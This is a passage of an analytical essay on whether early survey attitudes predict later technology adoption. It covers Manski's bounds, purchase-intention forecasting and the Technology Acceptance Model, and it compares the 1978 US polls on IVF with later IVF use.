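# How Well Early Attitudes to a New Technology Predict Its Later Adoption

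## What these surveys ask, and how to score them against later use

Before there was a predictive test for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, about two thirds of people at risk said they would take one. *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) counted the tests that British clinics ran between 1994 and 2014 and estimated that about one in six people at risk had taken one.

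Pollsters, companies and academics often ask people about a technology before anyone can buy it, and readers tend to treat the answers as forecasts. If half the public say they would ride in a driverless car, for example, readers may expect half the public to become customers. Such surveys have covered in vitro fertilisation (IVF), genetic tests, gene therapy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), home banking, driverless cars and chatbots, and in most of these cases enough time has passed to compare the answers with what people did. Similar surveys now cover AI agents that act on their own and techniques for enhancing healthy people, but for these it is mostly too early to make that comparison.

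### Approving, being willing, intending

*Approval* is the share of respondents who say a technology is acceptable or should be allowed, whether or not they would use it. *Stated willingness* is the share who say they would use it, often under a condition such as "if you could not have a child otherwise". An *intention* is a respondent's statement that they plan to use or buy something, ideally with a time limit or a probability. Approval may not match later use. A retired man can approve of a fertility treatment he will never need, and a woman who told a pollster she opposed it can book an appointment five years later, when she learns that she is infertile.

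Survey questions seem to predict later behavior better the closer they come to asking about a plan. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), the economist Thomas Juster reviewed surveys of American households and found that buying intentions had always tracked later purchases strongly, while general attitudes had tracked them much less, and in some studies hardly at all. This evidence is only suggestive, because such consumer attitudes differ from approval of a technology.

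Willingness and intention are harder to tell apart. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski 1989) distinguishes what people expect to do from what they would choose if they had to commit now. Suppose a woman thinks a new device has a 70% chance of being mildly useful to her and a 30% chance of being harmful, and that she will find out which before she has to decide. She should expect to buy it, because it will probably turn out to be useful. But if she had to commit today, she might well refuse, because the possible harm outweighs the small gain. Respondents asked "Would you use it?" could answer either question.

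### The denominator

*Uptake* is the share of the eligible population that has used the technology by a given date. The *eligible population* is everyone who meets the survey question's condition and could obtain the technology. The *conversion ratio* is uptake divided by stated willingness. A ratio of 1 means stated willingness matched uptake, and a ratio below 1 means it overpredicted uptake.

How well the survey predicted use then depends mostly on who counts as eligible. In an invented country of 10 million adults, 60% say they would use a certain fertility treatment if they could not otherwise have a child. Ten years after its launch, 150,000 people have used it.

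| Denominator | People | Uptake | Conversion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 10,000,000 | 1.5% | 0.025 |
| Adults who could not have a child otherwise | 500,000 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Those of them who can reach and afford a clinic | 250,000 | 60% | 1 |

The first row is a mistake, because respondents answered a conditional question and most adults never met the condition. Choosing between the other two rows takes judgement. The definition of eligibility supports using the last row, but a strict enough definition of "can afford" can raise a low ratio towards 1, because it excludes people who decided the treatment was not worth the money by counting them as unable to pay. The numerator and denominator should also describe the same people. If 80% of the eligible quarter of a million had said yes, compared with 60% of all adults, the ratio in the last row would be 0.75.

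Real denominators vary by similar factors. Myers (2004), in *Huntington's Disease Genetics*, estimated that about 120,000 Americans were at risk of the disease but only 40,000 to 60,000 were in the age range where people seek the test, so dividing by the smaller group doubles or triples any uptake rate. Published rates for the Huntington's test range from 5% to 44.7%, and Baig and colleagues warn that differences in method prevent direct comparison with their own figure. Some teams inflated uptake by dividing by only the people whom clinics had already identified as at risk, and some by ignoring the growth of the at-risk group as doctors diagnosed new patients.

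### Level and ranking

A survey can be scored on level, meaning how well it predicts the share of people who will act, or on ranking, meaning how well it predicts which people are likelier to act or which products will sell more. Suppose 60%, 40% and 20% of respondents say they would buy products A, B and C, and 15%, 10% and 5% later do. The survey ranked the products correctly but overstated each share fourfold. A company choosing which product to launch could have relied on it, but a ministry deciding how many clinics to build would have needed to know in advance to multiply the stated shares by 0.25.

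The same thing happens with real people. In autumn 1973 researchers asked members of the American high school class of 1972 what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and a year later asked what they had been doing. In Manski's analysis, 17% of the men expected to be taking vocational or technical courses and 5% were, a conversion ratio of about 0.3. Yet 16% of the men who had expected to take such courses were taking them, against 3% of those who had not expected to. The question greatly overestimated enrolment, but it was a decent way to identify the men who were more likely to enrol.

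Choice experiments, in which respondents pick among described products with varying prices and features, often get the level of demand wrong too. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed several dozen studies that compared such choices with real or more realistic ones. The evidence was mixed, but many of the studies found hypothetical bias (a difference between what people say they would do or pay and what they do when the choice is real) in how many people opted to buy and in their total willingness to pay. The same studies did not find it in the rate at which people traded one feature against another, once the analysts had corrected for differences of scale between the two kinds of data.

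A survey can predict the overall level of adoption correctly and still be wrong about individuals, because errors can cancel. If 50 people in 100 say they will buy and only the other 50 do, the conversion ratio is exactly 1 even though every individual prediction was wrong. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023) proposes measuring the mean-squared bias instead. This takes the difference between the actual and the stated chance of choosing for each kind of person, squares it, and averages the squares, so that overstatement by one kind of person doesn't offset understatement by another.

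That measure requires much richer data than two percentages. Researchers usually make a cruder check, asking one sample what they expect and a new sample later what happened. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) gives an American example. In 1994, working men gave an average chance of 15% that they would lack health insurance a year later, and 15% of a new sample of men in 1995 lacked it. The 1994 men also gave an average chance of 16% that they would be burgled, and 5% of the 1995 sample reported a burglary. These comparisons can test whether the average expectation was accurate, but not whether the people who gave high answers were the ones who later experienced the event.

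### Manski's bounds

Manski's 1990 article showed that a conversion ratio can fall below 1 even when people neither misjudge themselves nor try to please the interviewer.

Suppose each respondent knows the true chance, *q*, that he or she will act, given everything known on the day of the survey. If the pollster accepts only yes or no, the best answer is yes when *q* is above one half and no when it is below. Let *p* be the share who say yes.

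- Every yes-sayer has a *q* between 1/2 and 1, so between half and all of the yes-sayers will act.
- Every no-sayer has a *q* between 0 and 1/2, so between none and half of the no-sayers will act.
- Uptake is *p* times the share of yes-sayers who act, plus (1 − *p*) times the share of no-sayers who act.

Putting in the lowest values gives *p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is *p*/2. The highest values give *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1/2, which is (1 + *p*)/2. Hence

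*p*/2 ≤ uptake ≤ (1 + *p*)/2.

If 60% say yes, uptake could be anywhere from 30% to 80% even if every respondent answered as well as anyone could. The interval is always 50 points wide, whatever the share who say yes. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, treats this as an identification problem rather than a statistical one. Even an unlimited number of yes/no answers would leave the interval unchanged, because they don't reveal *q*, each respondent's own probability of adopting.

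In his extreme example, everybody has a 51% chance of acting, so everybody says yes and 51% act. The survey overshoots by 49 points even though nobody lied or misjudged their chances. If everybody has a 49% chance, everybody says no and nearly half act. A *stated refuser*, a respondent who says they would not use the technology, may therefore still adopt it. Among the young men of the 1972 class who did not expect to be working in October 1974, 42% were working then.

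Dividing the bounds by *p* gives limits for testing the conversion ratio. The lower limit is always 0.5, and the upper limit depends on *p* (about 1.33 when *p* is 60%). A ratio of 0.6 is therefore not evidence that respondents were dishonest, but a ratio below 0.5 means that at least one assumption has failed. The ratio in the Huntington's case is roughly a quarter, well below the lower limit.

The cut-off of one half assumes that respondents mind a wrong yes exactly as much as a wrong no. For any other threshold π, Manski shows that uptake lies between π*p* and *p* + π(1 − *p*), so the lowest possible conversion ratio is π. Loosely worded questions may have a low threshold. If people say yes to "would you consider using it?" whenever they see at least a 20% chance of using it, then 60% saying yes is compatible with uptake as low as 12%.

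The other assumptions are also demanding. Respondents must know their true chances of buying, which Manski himself came to think "implausible in the extreme" in many settings. I expect this to be least plausible for a technology nobody has used, because respondents have no friends or relatives who have used it to learn from. The sample must represent the population whose uptake is later measured. And no shock can hit everyone at once. If everyone has a 60% chance of buying because there is a 60% chance that the regulator will license the product, everyone says yes, and then either everyone buys or no one does. The bounds hold when illnesses, pay rises and changes of mind affect people independently. They fail when a single ban, safety scare or price collapse decides the outcome for everyone, and new technologies are unusually exposed to such events.

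Manski found that real answers about familiar choices sometimes fit the bounds and sometimes did not. Of the men in the class of 1972, 43% expected to be taking academic courses, which allows anything from 22% to 72%, and 33% were. The answers about vocational courses fell outside the bounds, since far fewer than half of the men who expected to take them did. In an American fertility survey, 40.5% of women in 1970 intended to have more children, and 34.0% had more within five years. The demographers who ran the study treated the gap as an error that needed explaining, although it is well within the bounds. But when the women who wanted another child were asked whether they meant to have it within two years, only 41% of those who said yes did, again fewer than half, against 29% of those who said no. Manski declined to guess at reasons for the failures, and he could not see what shared shock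 might have affected the school-leavers between 1973 and 1974.

Asking respondents for *q* directly avoids the wide interval. Juster had already interpreted a "yes" to mean that a purchase was more likely than not, and he proposed a question that named a product and a number of months and offered eleven answers, from "practically certain (99 in 100)" to "almost no chance (1 in 100)". If respondents know their chances and no common shock changes what they do, the average of their answers estimates uptake.

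### Why the comparisons are rough

The product that reaches the market is often not the one respondents had in mind. Manski calls the usual survey question an incomplete scenario, because it gives respondents only part of what they would know when actually choosing. Price and inconvenience are obvious omissions. *The Tiresias Complex* (Wexler 1992) reported, for example, that the first Huntington's test required many relatives of the person being tested to give blood and undergo neurological examinations, and that some people at risk said this put them off. From 1993 laboratories could read the mutation directly, so a respondent who had pictured a simple blood test was picturing this later version.

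Timing also makes scoring difficult, because a person who says "I would use it" has not said when. Uptake of 10% after five years might mean that the survey was wrong or that more people will adopt later. The share of a fixed group that has ever adopted a technology can only rise, so any ratio of uptake to stated intention depends on when it is measured, and two technologies can be compared only at similar ages. Asking about "the next twelve months" removes the ambiguity but is hard to do for a technology that may be decades from sale.

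Survey answers about a technology can't be scored against later use if the technology never becomes available. Respondents who said they would use a treatment that then failed in trials were neither right nor wrong. Haghani and colleagues note the same limit for choice experiments on products not yet sold, which have no real purchases to compare against. The cases with a measurable conversion ratio are therefore a selected group of technologies that worked well enough to be sold.

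## Purchase intentions and later sales of ordinary products

Surveys about cars and washing machines avoid most of these difficulties. Respondents have usually owned the product before, know roughly what it costs, and are generally asked about a period short enough for their answers to be checked. Surveys about a technology nobody has used will rarely be more accurate, so the record for ordinary products is a useful benchmark.

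Research on purchase intentions has a long record because companies depend on asking about them. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reviews sixty years of this research and cites a study in which 70 to 90% of market-research clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions. The standard question asks how likely the respondent is to buy a product within a given number of months, with five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy".

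### How closely intentions track behaviour

Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988), in *The Theory of Reasoned Action*, pooled earlier research on 87 behaviours and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If half of a group intend to do something and half of the group do it, this correlation means that about three quarters of those who intend to do it actually do it, compared with about a quarter of the others.

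But a correlation measures how well intentions rank people by their likelihood of acting, not how many people act. Suppose half the people in a survey intend to buy a product, and 48% of them do, along with 2% of the others. The correlation is 0.53, but only a quarter of the whole group bought the product, so the survey overstated uptake by a factor of two.

*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) reviewed 185 studies of a theory that predicts behaviour from people's intentions and how much control they think they have. The theory explained 27% of the variance in behaviour, close to the 28% explained by a correlation of 0.53. It explained 11 percentage points more when people reported their own behaviour than when researchers observed it or used objective records. Averages like these therefore probably overstate somewhat how well intentions predict behaviour,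 to the extent that they rely on self-reports.

The average also hides a lot of variation. Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997), in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2007, looked for the conditions that raise or lower the correlation. In the 2007 version they found that intentions track purchases more closely

- for existing products than for new ones;
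- over short horizons than over long ones;
- for durable goods than for non-durable ones;
- when the question names a brand or model than when it names a whole product category;
- when the comparison is with the rate at which people try the product than when it is with total market sales;
- when respondents judge several products side by side than when they judge one alone.

A survey about a future technology usually has three of these disadvantages, because the product is new, any sales are years away, and there is no brand yet to ask about.

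Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, expect purchase intentions to be useful when the purchase matters to the respondent, the respondent has a plan and can carry it out, little new information will arrive before the purchase, and the respondent makes the decision and answers truthfully. Someone about to replace an eight-year-old car meets all of these conditions. Someone asked about a product that is ten years away has no plan, and nearly all of the relevant information is still to come. Even after launch, people who intend to buy a radically new product are less likely to have decided when and how to buy it than people who want an improved version of something familiar.

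### Correcting the raw answers

Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, give three reasons why purchases differ from stated intentions. People misreport their intentions, often exaggerating them for new products, especially high-tech ones. Their intentions change after the survey, for example because their income or the price changes. And some people fail to act on an intention they still hold, because the shop has run out of the product or finding it takes more effort than they expected. These errors do not cancel out across respondents, so the predicted total is wrong too.

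Forecasters can look at what share of the people who gave each answer last time went on to buy, without working out why intentions and purchases differ. The table shows this method with invented numbers for a product that a company surveys people about every year.

| Answer | Share last year | Of these, bought within the year | Share this year | Expected buyers this year (% of all respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
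| Definitely will buy | 8% | 50% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Probably will buy | 24% | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Might or might not | 30% | 8% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Probably will not | 23% | 3% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Definitely will not | 15% | 1% | 15% | 0.2 |
| All | 100% | 12% | 100% | 13.2 |

This year 35% of respondents say they will definitely or probably buy, and the corrected forecast is that about 13% will. Roughly a quarter of the expected buyers come from the bottom three rows. That share is often higher for real products. In many of the surveys that Juster reviewed, most purchases came from people who had reported no plan to buy. Few of them bought, but they greatly outnumbered the people with plans.

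Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found that purchase rates for durable goods rose in a straight line with stated intention. For branded packaged goods they found a threshold, so a forecaster needs one slope for intentions below it and another for those above it.

A new product has no past sales, so companies borrow purchase rates from similar products or industry norms. The forecast's accuracy then depends on how well those rates fit the new product. If the people who answered "definitely" and "probably" in the table bought at half the borrowed rates, uptake would be 8% instead of 13%, and the company could not tell this from the survey. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, concluded that forecasters need some scale for converting stated intentions into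 expected purchases, and that questions about probability are more informative than yes-or-no questions.

Juster's scale asks people for the probability that they will buy, which leaves researchers less to convert when they turn the answers into a sales forecast. In a 1991 paper cited by Armstrong and colleagues, Day and others drew on two New Zealand studies and several older ones and judged that the scale predicted purchases substantially better than other intention scales. It also picks up unplanned purchases. Someone with an old car may have no plan to replace it, and so answer "no" to a question about plans, but still put the chance of buying at 20% because the car could break down.

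In *I Will … Sooner or Later*, which abridges their 2010 paper, Van Ittersum and Feinberg (2014) asked people how likely they were to buy a product within each of several periods. They recruited 354 students at an American university when mobile phones with GPS were just arriving. Half answered the conventional questions of how likely they were to buy one and when they expected to. The other half gave the chance, in steps of ten percentage points, that they would have bought one within three months, six months, and so on up to 36 months. The researchers fitted a curve to each student's answers and then followed about 40% of the students for two years.

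The curves correctly identified 81% of the students who bought a GPS phone and 87% of those who did not. Their predicted purchase dates were off by 3.6 months on average, compared with 5.5 months for the conventional likelihood scale and 8.8 months for the question about when they would buy. The published percentages match a group of 70 in which 31 bought the phone and the method predicted 30, so it seems to have predicted the total number of buyers accurately too. The method also needs no past sales data, which makes it attractive for products that are not yet on the market. But the group was small, and the students were predicting purchases of a version of something that people already owned and replaced about every two years.

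### Whether intentions improve on past sales

A corrected survey is worth paying for only if it forecasts better than last year's sales. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with four sets of data in which researchers had asked people what they intended to buy and later asked the same people what they had bought. A French car survey, which began in 1977, asked 2,190 to 2,890 people each October about the next 14 months. An American car survey from 1961 to 1965 had 4,000 to 12,000 respondents a year, and another, from 1987 to 1989, had at least 124,000 in each round. The fourth set covered wireless telephone service in the United States between 1993 and 1996, when it was still fairly new, and asked groups of 100 people about periods of two to twelve months.

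The comparison forecast was a simple extrapolation. Car sales showed no real trend, so Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the same share of people would buy a car as in the previous period. For wireless service, they added half of the historical growth rate.

They compared this with four ways of using intentions, three of which the invented numbers above can illustrate:

- *Multiple intender groups* is the method in the table. It gives 13.2%.
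- *Intender/non-intender groups* merges the answers into two groups, whose purchase rates are steadier because each group is larger. Last year 27.5% of those who answered "definitely" or "probably" bought the product, and 4.8% of the rest did. Applying those rates to this year's answers gives 12.7%.
- *Average intentions* turns the answers into scores from 1 down to 0 and subtracts last year's error. Last year the average score was 47% and 12% of people bought, an error of 35 points. This year's average score is 49%, so the forecast is 14%.
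- *Adjusted average intentions*, based on a 1995 model by Albert Bemmaor, also starts from the average but lets intenders and non-intenders differ in how likely they are to change their minds after the survey. If intenders drop their plans more often than non-intenders acquire them, the forecast falls below the average intention.

Finally, they took a plain average of the methods' forecasts. The next table gives the errors relative to those of a no-change forecast, so 0.60 means an error 40% smaller.

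| Product and horizon | Number of forecasts | Past sales | Typical intentions method | Adjusted average intentions | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars 1987–89, 6 months | 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| US cars 1961–65, 12 months | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French cars, 14 months | 10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| US wireless, 2 months | 24 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
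| US wireless, 4 months | 12 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| US wireless, 6 months | 8 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| US wireless, 12 months | 4 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Every intentions method forecast sales more accurately than extrapolating past sales did, for every product and horizon. Combining the intentions methods gave errors about a third smaller than extrapolation and 5.5% smaller than the typical intentions method. Adjusted average intentions did as well as the combination or slightly better, but Armstrong and colleagues had no reason to expect this beforehand. A forecaster who cannot tell which method will be most accurate is better off averaging them than picking one. The wireless forecasts only partly fit the rule that shorter horizons are easier to predict. They were least accurate at twelve months, but more accurate at six months than at two.

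The gain for a stable product is modest in absolute terms. About 20% of the French respondents bought a car in a given year. Extrapolation missed the number of buyers by about 3.3%, and Armstrong and colleagues put the error of the combined forecast at 2.3%.

The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests, because the only earlier comparison found the opposite. In 1997 Lee, Elango and Schnaars used surveys of American households by the Conference Board, a business research group, and found that past sales predicted sales of cars and houses better than intentions did. Armstrong and colleagues applied their own method to those data and the 1997 method to their own data. Each set of data gave the same result with either method, so the disagreement came from the data. They did not claim to have settled the matter, but they suspected the Conference Board's question, which allowed only yes,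 no and maybe, or its sample of about 3,000 households a month, which is small when few households buy a car or a house in any half-year. The Conference Board also never later asked its respondents whether they had bought anything, so the sales figures had to come from elsewhere.

All four methods need past sales data for calibration, and Armstrong and colleagues said they could draw no conclusion about new products.

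### Hypothetical bias

Economists can measure hypothetical bias by asking one group what they would pay for something and having another group actually pay. Haghani and colleagues summarise statistical reviews of such comparisons. These reviews suggest that the bias can distort estimates of willingness to pay by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13.

When people overstate what they would pay for a product by a given factor, the resulting error in predicted uptake can be small or very large, depending on the price. Suppose people's true valuations of a product are spread evenly between £0 and £100, and everyone overstates theirs by a factor of 1.2. At a price of £60, 50% say they would buy it and 40% do, a conversion ratio of 0.8. At £90, 25% say they would and 10% do, a ratio of 0.4. If everyone overstates by a factor of 3.13, the ratio at £90 falls to 0.14. Surveys should therefore be least accurate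 for expensive products that few people would actually buy at the asking price.

Results also differ by field. Choice experiments on consumer goods and transport usually show substantial bias, health experiments often show very little, and environmental studies are mixed. Some of the reviews suggest that the bias is smaller when people choose between described products than when they are asked directly for a price, but one found that indirect methods overstate willingness to pay by more.

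One likely cause is that people enjoy thinking well of themselves, and a hypothetical donation costs nothing. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found significant bias in choices about donating to a wildlife campaign, but none in choices about a voucher for the respondent's own use. Taylor and others also found much larger bias for planting trees in public spaces than for a private good. The same motive could lead people to understate their intention to use a morally contested technology, if they think a decent person would refuse it. Sun and Morwitz note that people underreport behaviour they consider undesirable and overreport behaviour they consider desirable.

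Another cause is that hypothetical answers have no consequences. Vossler and others concluded that people can answer truthfully about goods that are not bought and sold if they believe their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Most opinion polls give respondents no reason to believe this. Lack of effort also contributes. Sun and Morwitz describe respondents who find a question hard and take the first reasonable option, agree with any statement put to them, or choose at random.

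A study's design can also hide the bias. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found less bias when the same people made both the hypothetical and the real choices, and they thought this was because people were trying to look consistent.

### When asking changes behaviour

Consistency may matter outside the laboratory too. Several studies that Sun and Morwitz cite found that people who had answered a survey about their purchase intentions were later more likely to buy than similar people who had not been asked. One of these, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), found that the effect was smaller for people with more experience of the product.

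In *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) tested whether surveying people also makes intentions look like better predictors than they are. They used three large field studies that included both surveyed consumers and similar consumers who had not been surveyed, whose intentions they estimated with a statistical model. The link between intention and purchase was on average 58% stronger among the surveyed consumers. The researchers suggest that answering a survey leads people to form an intention or brings it to mind, and that people then act on it more than they otherwise would.

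The effect of asking is a problem for any study that surveys people and then follows the same people, as most studies of intentions do. To address it, Armstrong and colleagues checked their wireless results against a separate sample of households and against market-wide figures. Forecasts based on intentions were still more accurate than forecasts based on past sales, so the effect of asking cannot explain their whole result. The problem could be worse for a new technology, because nobody has experience with it and researchers will have surveyed almost none of its eventual adopters.

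### The Technology Acceptance Model

The Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989 to explain people's use of computer systems, holds that people who find a technology useful and easy to use form an intention to use it, and that this intention leads to use. A great many studies have tested the model, but most measure intention and not later use, because a questionnaire can measure intention in one sitting.

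In *Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?*, Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010) searched six digital libraries and found 79 studies, in 73 articles, that measured actual use. Intention usually correlated with use, while perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, the two attitudes on which the model rests, did so less often. Juster reported a similar pattern for household purchases, where plans predicted buying much better than general attitudes did.

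This count of studies shows how often a correlation appeared, but not how strong it was. Some of the 79 studies also measured use by users' own reports, which probably makes the predictions look better than they were, judging by Armitage and Conner's results. Turner and colleagues advised care in applying the model outside the settings where researchers had validated it. A technology that nobody can use yet is well outside those settings, because respondents have to rate its usefulness and ease of use from a description.

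Mahardika and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting consumers’ trial/adoption of new technology*, recommend asking people what they expect to do rather than what they intend to do. Expectations are steadier over time, and may predict adoption better, because people can allow for obstacles that their intentions leave out. The researchers add that the better question depends on what drives adoption of the particular technology.

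## In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising a woman's egg with sperm in a laboratory dish and placing the embryo in her uterus. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Within two weeks, two American polling companies had asked people whether they approved of the method and whether they would use it. Their answers can now be compared with more than four decades of use.

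### The August 1978 surveys

Gallup interviewed a national sample of adults from 4 to 7 August. Louis Harris and Associates telephoned 1,501 women from 4 to 6 August for *Parents* magazine. Both reports appear in the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). The Board was a federal panel considering whether the government could pay for IVF research.

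Gallup found that 93% had heard or read about the birth. Its interviewers then described the operation to everyone and gave one argument for each side: some people thought it "not natural", and others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise could not. After hearing this, 60% were in favour, 27% were opposed and 13% had no opinion. In a retrospective for Gallup, Kiefer (2003, *Gallup Brain*) reports a sample of 2,684 and 28% opposed. Gallup next asked people to suppose that they were married and wanted a child but could not have one. If the procedure would enable them to have a child, 53% were willing to undergo it, 36% were not and 11% did not know.

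The two answers were closely linked. Of those who favoured the operation, 83% said they would have it themselves, compared with 6% of those who opposed it. Some of this link may come from asking the questions one after the other, since people like to appear consistent. Churchgoers were the clearest exception, favouring the operation by 51% to 35% but splitting 44% to 44% on whether they would have it themselves.

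Among respondents who could explain the procedure correctly, 75% approved, compared with 53% of the rest. In its main report, which HEW (the Department of Health, Education and Welfare) published in 1979, the Board took this to mean that knowledge of IVF led to acceptance. But people who could explain it were also much more likely to have been to college, and college-educated people may have approved for other reasons. By contrast, *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology* cites a survey of 10,045 people who were trying to conceive, in which those who knew more about fertility held more negative beliefs about treatment.

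Harris asked many more questions than Gallup, and the level of support varied enormously with the wording.

| What women were asked in the Harris survey | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Should IVF be available to married couples who cannot otherwise have children? | 85% |
| Do you approve of the procedure? | 52% |
| Should federal money support further research? | 42% |
| Should it be available now, before more tests for birth defects? | 24% |
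| Should it be available to single women who cannot have children? | 22% |
| Should it be available to unmarried couples who cannot have children? | 21% |
| Should it be available to lesbians or homosexuals? | 11% |

In 1978, 85% of the women surveyed thought married couples should be able to have IVF, but 63% wanted it prohibited until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects. These answers are compatible if most women meant that couples should have it eventually. Either answer alone would give a very misleading picture of their views.

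Gallup made a similar mistake when it opened its report by saying that most Americans would approve if the government decided to fund IVF research. Its published questions were about the operation, not funding. Harris did ask about federal funding, and women opposed it by 50% to 42%.

In the Harris survey, 48% of women said they would consider IVF if they were unable to have a baby, and 44% said they would not. Slightly more women, 52%, told Gallup they were willing, even though "willing" is a stronger word than "consider". A likely reason is that Gallup told respondents to assume that the operation would work. When Harris asked women whether they would prefer adoption or IVF, 57% chose adoption, 21% chose IVF and 16% had no preference.

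Women closer to needing IVF were more willing to consider it. Of those who planned to have children, 62% would consider it, as would 55% of those who had had trouble having a baby because of a problem of their own. The second group's answers matter most, but it contained only about 260 women, so its figure could easily be off by six percentage points.

### How many people use it

American clinics reported KevinMD's *How to read IVF success rates before choosing a clinic* (2026) total of 100,158 IVF babies for 2024.

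More than 100,000 babies were born through IVF in the United States in 2024, from 449,772 treatment cycles at 364 clinics, all members of the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology. The society's press release, *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026), called this a milestone. IVF accounted for about 2.8% of the country's 3,628,934 births that year, a total reported in HealthDay's *Fertility rate decreased 1 percent from 2023 to 2024* (2025).

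That is probably a slight undercount, because some clinics do not belong to SART. ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025) reports that SART counted 91,771 babies for 2022. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 98,289. If the gap was similar in 2024, the true share was nearer 3%.

The share of US births from IVF has grown steadily, from 1.5% in 2013 (BioEdge, *IVF births in US hit 1.5%*) to 2.0% in 2018 (HealthDay, 2022) and about 2.6% in 2022. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) put IVF at nearly two in every 100 Australian births by about 2001, a level the United States reached some 17 years later. Britain's current share is roughly the same as America's, while Australia's and Denmark's are roughly twice as high or more.

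The share of births from IVF does not show how many women have tried it, since many who try it never have a baby as a result. Nugent and Chandra (2025) analysed a national survey of 4,856 women from 2022 and 2023 in *Use of Fertility Services in Women Ages 20−49 in the United States*. They estimated that 1.6% had ever had IVF or a similar procedure, while 10.4% had had some medical help to get pregnant.

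### The conversion ratio

The table compares that 1.6% with women's answers to the Harris survey. The 58% in the top row is HEW's figure for women of childbearing age who would consider IVF, and the 55% is for women with fertility problems.

| Denominator | Share of women | Uptake | Stated willingness | Conversion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women aged 20–49 | 100% | 1.6% | 58% | 0.03 |
| Women who have had trouble having a baby | 28% | 6% | 55% | 0.10 |
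| Women who have had medical help to get pregnant | 10.4% | 15% | 55% | 0.28 |
| Women who have taken ovulation drugs | 4.5% | 36% | 55% | 0.65 |

The top row gives the same ratio, 0.03, calculated with Gallup's 53% of all adults. This low figure is very weak evidence that the polls were wrong, because most women never met the condition in the question.

The second row is the closest to "infertile women", but it is unreliable. Its 28% comes from Harris, who counted women of all ages in 1978 who had tried to get pregnant for a full year without success or had heard from a doctor that they would have trouble. Many such women later conceive without IVF. The third row leaves out infertile women who never saw a doctor about it, and Nugent and Chandra warn that people who use fertility services may not be typical of everyone with fertility problems. The bottom row assumes that every IVF patient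 had also taken ovulation drugs, and it takes their use as a rough sign that a woman had gone beyond tests.

None of these is the group Gallup described, which is women who want a child and can have one only through IVF. Nobody seems to have counted them, but we can work out what different group sizes would imply. If 2.9% of women aged 20 to 49 had ever been in that position, then 55% of them have used IVF, exactly as the survey predicted. If 5.8% had, the ratio of actual to predicted use is 0.5, the lowest that Manski's bounds allow for respondents who know their own chances. The 1978 polls therefore overpredicted by more than his bounds allow only if the true figure is above 5.8%. I think it is probably between 2.9% and 5.8%, but the evidence is thin.

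The 1.6% figure understates lifetime use, because many of the women Nugent and Chandra counted are in their twenties or thirties and may have IVF later. But uptake among the people Gallup surveyed in 1978 must have been well below 1.6%. The most willing age group, those aged 25 to 29 (65% said yes), turned 45 between 1994 and 1998, when IVF was much rarer than it is now. The ratios in the table therefore compare the answers of one generation with the behaviour of its children and grandchildren.

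The surveys were better at predicting which groups would use fertility treatment more. In 1978, 66% of people in Gallup's top income band were willing to use IVF, against 39% in the bottom one, and 55% of white respondents were willing, against 34% of non-white respondents. In 2022–23, 14.8% of women in the highest income band had had medical help to get pregnant, against 5.0% in the lowest, as had 12.4% of white women and 7.1% of black women. But price alone could produce the same ordering, so this is weak evidence that the poll measured what people wanted.

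### Why use fell short of willingness

#### Price and public funding

A cycle of IVF costs an uninsured American well over $10,000, but neither Gallup nor Harris mentioned a price in the questions about personal use. Nugent and Chandra's figures suggest that money matters. Among women with private health insurance, 13.6% had had medical help to get pregnant, against 4.4% of those with public insurance and 5.4% of the uninsured. About 5.9% of women in both the richest and the poorest group had had medical help to prevent a miscarriage, so the gap in help getting pregnant is not simply due to poorer women seeing doctors less. Some of the gap may reflect need, since richer women tend to start families later, when more of them have trouble conceiving.

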